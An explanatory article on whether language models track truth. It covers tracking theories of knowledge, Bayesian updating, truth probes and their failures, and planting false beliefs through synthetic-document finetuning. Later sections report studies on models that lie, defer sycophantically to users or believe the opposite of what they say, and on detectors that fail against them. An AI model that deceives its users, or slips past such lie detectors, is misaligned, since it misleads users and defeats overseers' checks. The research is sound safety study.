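# Can capable AI systems be trusted to track truth? Factual knowledge, belief and updating in language models

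## What does it mean to track the truth, and how does a language model take in information?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Models such as Claude and Gemini answer factual questions on almost any subject, and their answers are often right. Philosophers described truth tracking long before such models existed. It means holding a claim because it is true, so that the belief would differ if the facts differed. A model can give many correct answers without tracking the truth in this sense, and the difference shows when the facts change, or when someone gives the model a correction or a misleading document.

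*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 30 well-known riddles, asking each riddle ten times with extended reasoning switched off. Claude Opus 4.6 got 97.7% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.0%. The researchers then changed a few words in each riddle so that the trick no longer applied. For example, "Feed me I live, give me water I die" describes fire, but changing "die" to "thrive" makes it describe a plant, or any living thing. On the altered riddles, Gemini still scored 86.0%, while Opus fell to 34.6%.

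Judged only by the first pair of scores, the two models look equal. Memory alone does not explain the gap, because each could complete 43% of the original riddles almost verbatim from their opening words. Gemini still mostly answered the question as written. Across the nine models, the better a model remembered a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version.

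Extended reasoning might have corrected some of those answers, but models that did use it have failed in a similar way. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed pictures to five models of that year, three of them reasoning models. All five correctly identified and counted everything in ordinary images of things like animals and logos. When the researchers altered the pictures, adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, average accuracy fell to 17.05%, and about three quarters of the answers were the ones that would have been right for the unaltered picture.

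### Nozick's two conditions

The philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory of knowledge on tracking in 1981. As Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, sets it out, a person knows a claim when the claim is true, the person believes it, and two further conditions hold:

- **Sensitivity:** if the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
- **Adherence:** if the claim were true, the person would believe it.

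Nozick meant adherence to require more than a true belief. The person must also believe the claim in nearby possible situations where circumstances differ a little and the claim remains true. A belief fails this condition if a trivial accident would have dislodged it. Sensitivity concerns the closest situations in which the claim is false. In Bertrand Russell's example, a simple failure of sensitivity, someone glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right and forms a true belief about the time. A glance ten minutes later would have produced the same belief, which would then have been false.

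According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), most epistemologists today reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge, chiefly because of an argument by Keith DeRose. Suppose George can see his hands. His belief that he has hands is sensitive, because he would have noticed if he had lost them. His belief that he is not the handless victim of a demon who feeds him the illusion of hands is not sensitive, because if it were false, the demon would be deceiving him and he would still hold it. A sensitivity requirement therefore commits us to saying that George knows he has hands but does not know that he isn't a handless victim of deception, a conjunction that DeRose called "abominable".

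That objection counts against tracking as part of a definition of knowledge, but much less against tracking as a property to test for, because a tester can choose an ordinary alternative, change the facts and see whether the answer changes with them. Another problem does affect testing. Nozick imagined a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well, but whose family would have kept him away and told her he was fine if he had been ill. She seems to know he is well, yet she would have believed it either way. Nozick responded by holding fixed the method she used to form the belief. If she had looked at her grandson when he was ill, she would have noticed. Barrington replies that nothing settles how finely to describe the method. If we describe it as "watching him zip around", the evidence can no longer vary, and the belief again stops being sensitive. Testers of language models face the same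 choice. A model might revise its answer when the evidence comes in a retrieved document but ignore the same evidence in a user's message, so a finding about tracking applies to a particular way of presenting the facts.

### Training and context

Before an answer can depend on a fact, the fact has to reach the model, and it can do so by two routes.

Training changes a language model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine what it predicts from any given text. A program runs the model on existing text, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual continuation becomes more probable. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous collection of documents, and finetuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set. Afterwards only the altered weights remain, so there is no list of facts that anyone could look up or correct line by line.

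Context is the text a model has available when it answers, including the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents a search tool has fetched. It affects the answer without changing the model's weights. Adapting to a new task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*). After the conversation ends, the model no longer has the information from its context unless someone supplies it again.

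The main consequence for tracking, which Reynolds (2026) draws out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, is that once training is over, a new fact cannot affect the output of a model that works from its weights alone. Such a model can still benefit from corrections that people made in the past, because the training text reflects them. Correcting a new error requires new input, such as a retrieved record, a measurement or the failure of a program that the model runs. A model that names the holder of some office from its weights may well be right, but it would give the same name if the office had changed hands yesterday. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, for any patterned support that helps a system get things right.

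Models can typically use a new fact that appears in the prompt, but ordinary finetuning on an individual fact often fails to produce a coherent update, as *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) reports. In the well-known "reversal curse", for example, a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained models on facts one after another, and under every training method, varied examples of a fact helped the models answer unseen questions better than strict repetition did. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) distinguishes in its title between learning a fact and learning to retrieve it, so a wrong answer after finetuning may mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact but didn't retrieve it for that particular question.

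### What next-token prediction rewards

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *PretrainRL* (2026) states the objective as minimising the average over the training text of

−Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

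where xᵢ is the token at position i. Truth does not appear in the formula. Suppose that 70% of the texts which raise some question give a false answer and 30% give the true one. A model that puts probability q on the false answer pays on average −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. There the penalty is 0.61 (in natural logarithms). A better-informed model that gave the falsehood only 10% would pay 1.64. The ideal predictor of this text repeats the mistake as often as people do.

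Real training text is less simple, and truth might have an advantage there because true statements are consistent with each other while errors vary. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models trained from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The study compared the probability a model gave the correct solution with the total it gave to that solution and all the errors the problem could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution a 50% share. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main series, with 86 million parameters (another word for weights), gave it 59.0%, while the smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5%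 and 48.8% at every size, slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions were shorter.

So truth had a mild advantage over noise but none over a consistent falsehood. One false rule, constructed differently, did lose to the truth, and Krestnikov could not establish why. These are also tiny models doing mathematics. But the result fits the arithmetic above, because the objective penalises what is hard to predict, and a consistent error is easy to predict.

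Training a model to predict text can still lead it to represent truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that false statements tend to appear together. A page claiming the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second. In a toy version, each training text contains two statements, which are both true with probability ρ and otherwise both random. When there are many possible answers, identifying the kind of text lowers the model's prediction loss on the second statement by −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ). This reduction is largest when the two kinds are equally common. Small models trained on such data developed an internal signal that separated true statements from false ones.

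The evidence that this holds for real text is weaker. In a set of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label marks events that did not happen, and an accurate article may correctly report that they didn't. In the toy version, "true" means the answer that is frequent in the training data, so the signal would follow a widespread error just as closely.

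In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model fitted well to error-free text will still generate some errors, because certain facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point more, on average, than admitting ignorance.

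### Credence and Bayes' rule

Riddles have right and wrong answers, but much evidence only makes a claim more or less likely, and a model that tracks the truth should change its confidence by the right amount. Checking this requires measuring the model's credence, the probability between 0 and 1 that a person or model gives to a claim. The credence before a piece of evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. Whether a model's credence counts as a belief depends on further criteria.

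Bayes' rule connects them, and it is easiest to use with odds. A credence p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so a credence of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 4 and the evidence is three times likelier if the claim is true. The posterior odds are 3 to 4, which is a credence of 3/7, or about 0.43. The evidence was fairly good and the claim is still more likely false than true. A second, independent piece of the same strength brings the odds to 9 to 4 and the credence to about 0.69. Independence matters here: a second newspaper that copied its story from the first adds almost nothing. Where the evidence is the word of a source with known accuracy, the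 ratio can come from that accuracy.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim are log(p/(1 − p)), and in the example they start at −1.39, rise by 1.10 to −0.29, and rise by another 1.10 to 0.81. Equally strong pieces of evidence change the log-odds by the same amount from any starting point, so the scale is convenient for comparing how much a model's credence changed with how much it should have changed. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used it this way in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, taking the probability a model gives to a string of words as a proxy for its credence.

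A model can update too much or too little. In the example, treating the ratio of 3 as if it were 30 would raise the credence from 0.2 to 0.88, while ignoring most or all of the evidence would leave it at or near 0.2. Both errors occur in older models. When Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 misleading explanations alongside arithmetic word problems, its average stated confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. GPT-4o became slightly less confident. The models that Imran and colleagues tested, which had at most about 15 billion parameters and no training beyond pretraining, updated too little. On average, the most responsive moved a little under half the warranted distance in log-odds, which in the example would leave the credence at about 0.30 instead of 0.43.

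A model can fail to track the truth by accepting whatever it reads or by never revising its beliefs. A model that accepts whatever it reads fails Nozick's sensitivity condition, because it would accept a claim even if it were false, as long as someone asserted it. A model that never revises fails sensitivity whenever one of its beliefs goes out of date, and fails adherence whenever it needs evidence to arrive at a truth. Testing for only one of these errors can reward the other, since a model that never revises scores perfectly on resisting false claims and a model that accepts everything scores perfectly on accepting corrections.

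## What separates believing a claim from merely representing it?

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. The answer depended on the role given in the prompt. As a helpful assistant, a model answered that the landing was real, but as "a staunch conspiracy theorist", it answered that the government had faked it in a secret Hollywood studio. Both answers required the model to represent the same claim, because a system has to represent a claim to deny it, quote it or write a character who holds it. Belief must require something more, and there are several accounts of what that is.

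### Does understanding a claim already involve accepting it?

Researchers disagree about whether people can understand a claim without at first believing it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert compared two views in *How Mental Systems Believe* (1991). On the view he traced to Descartes, a person first understands a claim and then accepts or rejects it. On the view he traced to Spinoza, understanding a claim includes accepting it, and rejecting it is a second step that takes effort and can fail. If a person is interrupted just after understanding a claim, Descartes's view predicts that she will be undecided whether the claim is true or false, while Spinoza's predicts that she will believe it even if it is false.

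Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone tested this in 1990 by teaching people invented vocabulary, such as "a monishna is a star", and telling them after each sentence whether it was true or false. On some trials a tone interrupted them. The interruptions led people to later remember false sentences as true, but not true ones as false. In a 1993 experiment, people read crime reports in which the colour of the text marked some statements as false. Those who had to do a second task while reading recommended much longer prison sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse.

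Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued against the Spinozan view in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). They reasoned that communication would not have lasted if listening regularly left people worse off, so people should have ways of filtering what others tell them. They described one kind of filter that assesses whether the speaker is competent and honest, and another that checks the content against what the listener already believes. Neither could work on Gilbert's invented vocabulary, since nobody has prior beliefs about monishnas or any reason to care about them. Experiments since Gilbert's support that criticism. Uri Hasson and colleagues (2005) found no such effect of interruption when it was informative to learn that a statement was false, and Tobias Richter and colleagues (2009) found that people with relevant background knowledge rejected false statements even when distracted.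 The Spinozan effect seems real for claims that people cannot check against anything, but the Spinozan view is doubtful as a general account of understanding.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that whether a system has beliefs depends on how well we can predict its behavior by taking what he called the intentional stance. Taking this stance means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. A person playing against a chess program does this when she expects it to protect its queen, though she knows nothing about its code. For Dennett, if such predictions are reliable, the system has the beliefs we attribute to it, and there is no further inner fact about whether it has them.

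Eric Schwitzgebel's account also starts from what a believer tends to do. To believe that a bridge is closed is to be disposed to say so when asked, to take another route, to infer that traffic elsewhere will be heavy, and to feel surprise at seeing cars on it. Someone can have only some of these dispositions. A man who has read that the bridge is closed and would tell you so may still drive towards it out of habit the next morning. Schwitzgebel calls such cases in-between believing, and he thinks that once we have described the man's dispositions, no question remains about whether he "really" believes the bridge is closed.

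Both accounts can apply to a language model, if we leave aside whether it feels surprise, but they are hard to apply because its dispositions change so much with the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues stipulate that a model's "default belief" is what the helpful assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. In practice, they require the same answer in five out of five samples. If the model contradicts this default while playing a conspiracy theorist, they count that as a lie. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a user who reads a falsehood is misinformed whatever role produced it. A follower of Dennett might describe the same model as an actor that believes the landing happened and is playing a part, and would want to know whether that description predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives.

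### The case against ascribing beliefs

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in language models at all. Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare-bones language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. Emily Bender and colleagues had earlier called such models "stochastic parrots" on similar grounds. Herrmann and Levinstein reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that we can't infer how a trained system earns its reward just from what training rewards. Natural selection rewards reproduction, not true belief, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Similarly, a model might track what is true because that helps it predict text.

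Besides the parrot argument, Goldstein and Levinstein answer two other challenges. One is that models have no bodies or senses to connect their words to the world, and the other is that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain their behaviour. They conclude that none of the three succeeds. However, the shortcut challenge is partly empirical, and it is sometimes right about particular answers. For example, a model that solves a famous riddle and then gives the same solution to an altered version was probably relying on memory. The replies establish only that no general argument from training rules beliefs out. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that models may turn out to have nothing inside them that deserves to be called a belief.

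### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Economists and decision theorists usually measure a person's beliefs through her choices. One method pays her according to a forecast. If she announces the probability x for a claim, she receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her actual credence is p, she expects to receive

p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

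which is largest at x = p, so she does best by reporting honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this cannot work on a language model, which receives no money and may not want any. They also thought that models offered too little other behaviour to interpret. That is less true of models that use tools. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, for example, check whether a model relies on a claim about baking temperatures when it writes code for a smart oven. But researchers can also do something with a model that they cannot do with a person, which is to read and alter every number in its computation. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal tag that marks claims as true or false, or as more or less likely, and they give four standards for counting such a tag as a belief.

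The first is accuracy. The tags should mostly be right on settled questions that the model should know about. We ascribe beliefs partly to explain why a system succeeds, and mostly false beliefs would not explain that.

Coherence requires a model's credences to be consistent with one another. A model that gives "Paris is in France" a credence of 0.95 should give the negation about 0.05, should give "Paris is in France and Proust was French" no more than 0.95, and should not change its credence when someone rewords the sentence. Researchers can test this without knowing whether the claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's credences for the two should add up to 1.

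Uniformity means that the same kind of tag works for claims about cities, arithmetic and job applicants. We require it partly for the practical reason that we want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where we don't already know the answers, and a tag that we have to rediscover for each subject wouldn't help us do that.

Finally, the model has to use the tag in producing its output. Suppose it recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" is tagged as false, and the model then recommends holding up a newspaper instead, the tag functioned as a belief. All four standards are matters of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief has to be over time.

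### How a truth probe works

The usual tool for finding such a tag is a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. As a model processes text, it passes each token through a series of layers, and after each layer it has a list of numbers for that token, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, there are 32 layers and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train their probes as follows:

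1. They collect simple statements labelled true or false, half of each. One set has 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. They run the model on each sentence and save the activation at the final full stop in one chosen layer. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token is where the model could have stored a judgement about the whole sentence.
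3. They subtract the average activation, so that what remains is how each sentence differs from the rest.
4. They fit a list of weights w, one for each number in the activation h, so that σ(w·h) comes out near 1 for true sentences and near 0 for false ones. Here w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.
5. They test the probe on the 478 sentences they kept out of the fitting.

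The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found one more simply, by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, let the true statements average (2, 1) and the false ones (0, 1). The direction is then (2, 0) and the midpoint is (1, 1). A new statement with activation (1.5, 3) differs from the midpoint by (0.5, 2), so its weighted sum is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 1, and the probe's reading is σ(1), or about 0.73. So far, this reading only measures how much the new activation resembles those of the true statements in the training set, which doesn't establish that it is the model's credence.

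A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Marks and Tegmark tested whether LLaMA-2-13B uses such information by giving it the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asking whether it was true. They then replaced individual activations with those from a run on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. Replacing activations at the end of the statement shifted the model's answer towards "true", which suggests that the model stores information there that it uses to judge the statement.

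### Truth, or something that goes along with it?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed how easily a probe can pick up something other than truth. They trained probes on activations from LLaMA 30b, using an approach that other researchers had reported as successful. The probes classified unseen scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy, depending on the layer. When they negated the facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. They then trained new probes that also saw the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies. These probes classified only 53% to 60% of the negated facts correctly.

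Better training data can fix the problem with negation, but people can still label only claims whose truth is already settled. On those claims, being true coincides with being easy to verify online, being accepted by scientists, and being believed by most Westerners. A probe that detects any of these properties will score just as well as one that detects truth, and the difference will appear only on disputed or unknown claims, where nobody can check the probe's output. Training for coherence does not solve this problem. Contrast-consistent search uses no labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive opposite values, but a direction that tracks what most Westerners believe would also meet that condition.

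Marks and Tegmark had a good argument that the directions separating true statements from false ones in a model don't just track how probable the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Across their negated sentences about cities, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63, yet they still found directions that separated true from false, and in larger models these applied to a wider range of statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and", and somewhat less well on pairs joined by "or".

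### Do truth directions hold across contexts?

Poulis and colleagues found that how well a probe handles negation depends heavily on the layer. They scored probes by the chance that a random true statement gets a higher reading than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on simple city statements in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B scored close to 0 on negated versions, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. The choice of layer does not fully explain the 2023 failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann read late layers, though they used an older model and a different kind of probe.

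Probes did worse on harder statements. A probe trained to judge how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 when the list had five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact changed the truth direction almost completely in many layers. All four models in the study had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers did not check whether the models could answer the questions themselves, so some of the weak results may come from statements on which a small model has no view. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses a probe with more than two classes, whereas an ordinary probe has to place every statement somewhere between true and false.

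Probes carried over better between subjects in a larger model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B carried over well between truths of definition, fact, logic, ethics and fiction. This looks like strong evidence of uniformity, but the transfer to fiction is a reason for caution. If a direction learned from facts about boiling water also marks "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, then it marks what is correct within some frame of reference, and a reader can know what is correct within Tolkien's story without believing that any of it happened.

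The same probes were near chance, at about 0.55, on cases where the model had abandoned its first answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Ying and colleagues call this sycophantic lying, but a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have changed its credence, in which case a truth probe has nothing to detect. A probe separated these cases reliably only if its training included examples of them. One trained on every kind of case together did well on all of them, so some general direction exists. That direction best meets the standard of uniformity, but directions specific to one subject better met the standard of use. Pushing activations along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while pushing along the subject-specific ones made the model more confident in correct answers.

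A conversation can reverse a probe's readings. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed scripted dialogues to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. In one script, the model praises the power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. After this dialogue, false answers to questions about chakras had higher readings than the true ones, while readings for unrelated science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed too, from 77.8% correct to none. The reversal happened even though the researchers had trained the probe to give stable readings when the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for wrong answers.

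Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change of belief. In a script where two copies of the model argue about whether they are conscious, the probe's readings switched with each speaker, and a transcript written by a different model had much the same effect as a real conversation. Science fiction stories clearly presented as fiction changed the readings far less. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect, so the model could write about a claim at length without its activations marking it as true. This is some of the best evidence that representing a claim and treating it as true are different states inside a model. The role-play results also limit how useful probes are, because a reading that changes whenever the role changes adds little to what we would learn by asking the model in that role.

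Von Klinski and colleagues examined what the existing probes respond to. They collected 8,916 answers from three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters, which answered both as themselves and in 15 roles, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Many of the eight probes they took from earlier work failed to separate true answers from false ones, especially when both appeared under the same role. The researchers then built tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model must answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Two other tests set truth against the likelihood of the text and against a character's private belief. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new probe, whose training included correct answers that violate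 instructions, passed all three. Researchers can therefore remove particular correlates once they have identified them, but passing these tests doesn't rule out others.

The hardest test is a model that believes the opposite of what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 such models and used their written reasoning to verify what they believed. In earlier tests on 31 models of up to a trillion parameters, where a prompt told the model to lie, all four detection methods had worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every method based on activations or output probabilities performed much worse. Only a judge that read the model's reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and the comparison favoured it because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support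 confident claims about what a model believes. This caution applies to any study that uses probes as evidence of belief, including the work by Slocum and colleagues on claims planted by finetuning.

### It is raining, but I don't believe it

Another approach is to test whether models understand what belief commits a speaker to. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true at once, since it often rains without our knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert the whole sentence. The usual explanation is that people present themselves as believing what they assert, so the second half denies the belief that the speaker conveyed in the first.

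In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 200 sentences of this form on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open models of up to 36 billion parameters. Overall, the models ranked the sentences as people do, as less sensible than "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" and more sensible than "The side gate is closed, but it isn't." Rewording made little difference. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with extended reasoning and by 40 without. This is the right response, because reading aloud asserts nothing, and it shows that the models were not simply reacting to a familiar string of words.

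The researchers then asked whether the judgement comes from reasoning about speakers. They described 12 situations that Robin might be in and had each model rate how likely she was to say various things in each. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and had it rate which situations Robin might be in. If the second set of ratings rests on the first, then

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

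which is Bayes' rule again. A model that thinks Robin would never say the sentence in some situation should, on hearing it, rule that situation out, however common the situation is.

Most models were inconsistent in how they used and interpreted statements about belief. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe, such as a safety inspection, but cannot bring herself to believe it. When choosing what Robin would say, most models had her say that the walkway isn't safe and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe it." Yet when interpreting the sentence they had ruled out, they took it to come from someone in her position. Without extended reasoning, these mismatches occurred in 2% to 34% of the situations where they were possible, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the range rose to between 27% and 58%.

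The written reasoning suggests why. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning texts. When the sentence came without context, 70% of all the texts went straight from a rule about the paradox or sincere assertion to the verdict that the sentence makes no sense. In the walkway case, the context makes the sentence acceptable, but Haiku cited such a rule every time and rejected the sentence about half the time. Zheng and colleagues treat these texts as further behaviour to explain, not as a record of how the model reached its answer.

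The "speaker" in this study is a model's prediction of what Robin would say, so we can't conclude from the results whether Haiku believes its own assertions. The researchers also ran the comparison only on models, and people might show mismatches too. The study does show that a model can state what it knows about belief and apply it to the textbook example, but doesn't use that knowledge consistently when working out what a particular speaker thinks. By Schwitzgebel's account, that is an in-between case, much like the man who knows the bridge is closed and drives towards it.

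## How deep do beliefs planted by training go?

Researchers can study belief in a language model by planting a false claim. They then check whether the model only repeats the claim, or also acts on it, defends it and represents it like something it learned in pretraining. A planted belief could also have practical uses, as bait in a test for misbehaviour or as a replacement for dangerous knowledge, but only if the model relies on it.

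Slocum and colleagues use the term belief depth for how closely a planted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining, and they measure it in three ways. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks where it matters only indirectly. Robustness is whether the claim survives when the model examines its own beliefs or someone argues against the claim. For internal representation, they use a truth probe to test whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

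### Three ways to plant a claim

All three methods start from several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, because a single sentence would leave too much unspecified. For example, the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance doesn't specify whether a year on Earth would still have the same length.

Prompting does not change a model's weights. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (instructions given to a model before the conversation begins), each meant to be as convincing as possible. For each claim, the researchers kept the prompt that worked best.

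Mechanistic editing changes a small part of the weights. The researchers used AlphaEdit, which finds a layer where the model stores a fact and alters that layer so that the internal representation of the subject leads to a new answer. The edited model should complete "The optimal temperature for cake baking is" with 450°F instead of 350°F. The method limits the change so that other facts stay mostly intact. It suits single associations, so the researchers had to cut each description into one-sentence claims. But a short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and a longer one fills the representation of the subject with irrelevant detail.

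Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on thousands of machine-written texts that all presuppose the claim. To produce these texts, a language model first lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. It then proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them. Slocum and colleagues produced 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens, for roughly $80.

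Training on these documents alone made the model bring up the claim where it didn't belong. To reduce this, the researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages and began every synthetic document with a short tag, which the model read but did not learn to produce. The model could then learn the claim while associating talking about it with the tag.

### Twenty-four false claims

In the main experiments, the researchers planted one claim at a time in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the 24 claims by how strongly they conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. Nine were egregious, and the other three classes had five claims each.

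| Class | Example of a planted claim | What the model knew before |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days and never imposed the tariffs | Nothing, because its training data ended earlier |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that rules the claim out on inspection |
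| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science that contradicts it |

The planted claim about cakes, for example, is that professional bakers heat their ovens to 450°F and use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The researchers classed it as egregious.

To test how broadly the model applied the planted claim, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven or a web page with a sample recipe. They also asked what temperature safety rules a commercial bakery should have, and requested a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from guessed quantities, of how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Maintenance spending depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the planted claim or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous responses.

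For the challenge, they also planted the cake claim in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In one published example, they told it to think critically about its own knowledge, and it wrote that 350°F is common advice but concluded that 450°F was best.

The probe test used multiple-choice questions with one true and one planted answer, such as 350°F and 450°F. The researchers attached each answer to the question and read the activations of Llama's layer 35. They counted the planting as successful only if the probe classified the planted answer as true and the true answer as false. This reversal was common in three of the four classes of claims, but not in the most egregious class. So a model can give 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes, and even reason its way to that answer, while its activations may not represent the claim like ordinary knowledge.

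### Which planted claims survive a challenge?

Prompted and finetuned models both used their planted claims in indirectly related tasks, though less reliably when the claims were egregious. Mechanically edited models mostly did not. A model finetuned on the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Finetuned models also answered in line with the claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

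One published example compares finetuning, prompting and model editing as ways to plant the claim that traders unconsciously choose prices that match Fibonacci ratios. Each model made a Fermi estimate of the yearly tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The finetuned model cited invented brain-scan research as a reason for growing demand and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the planted claim but estimated $23 million, and the edited model reached $23.4 million without using it. These are single answers that depend on many other guesses, so the difference in dollars is weak evidence of how often each method works.

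The models differed more consistently when the researchers challenged them. In one system prompt, the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". One planted claim was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, when in fact they rejected it. Under this instruction, the finetuned model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model said that voters had defeated it, and even corrected the amendment's name, which the planted story had changed.

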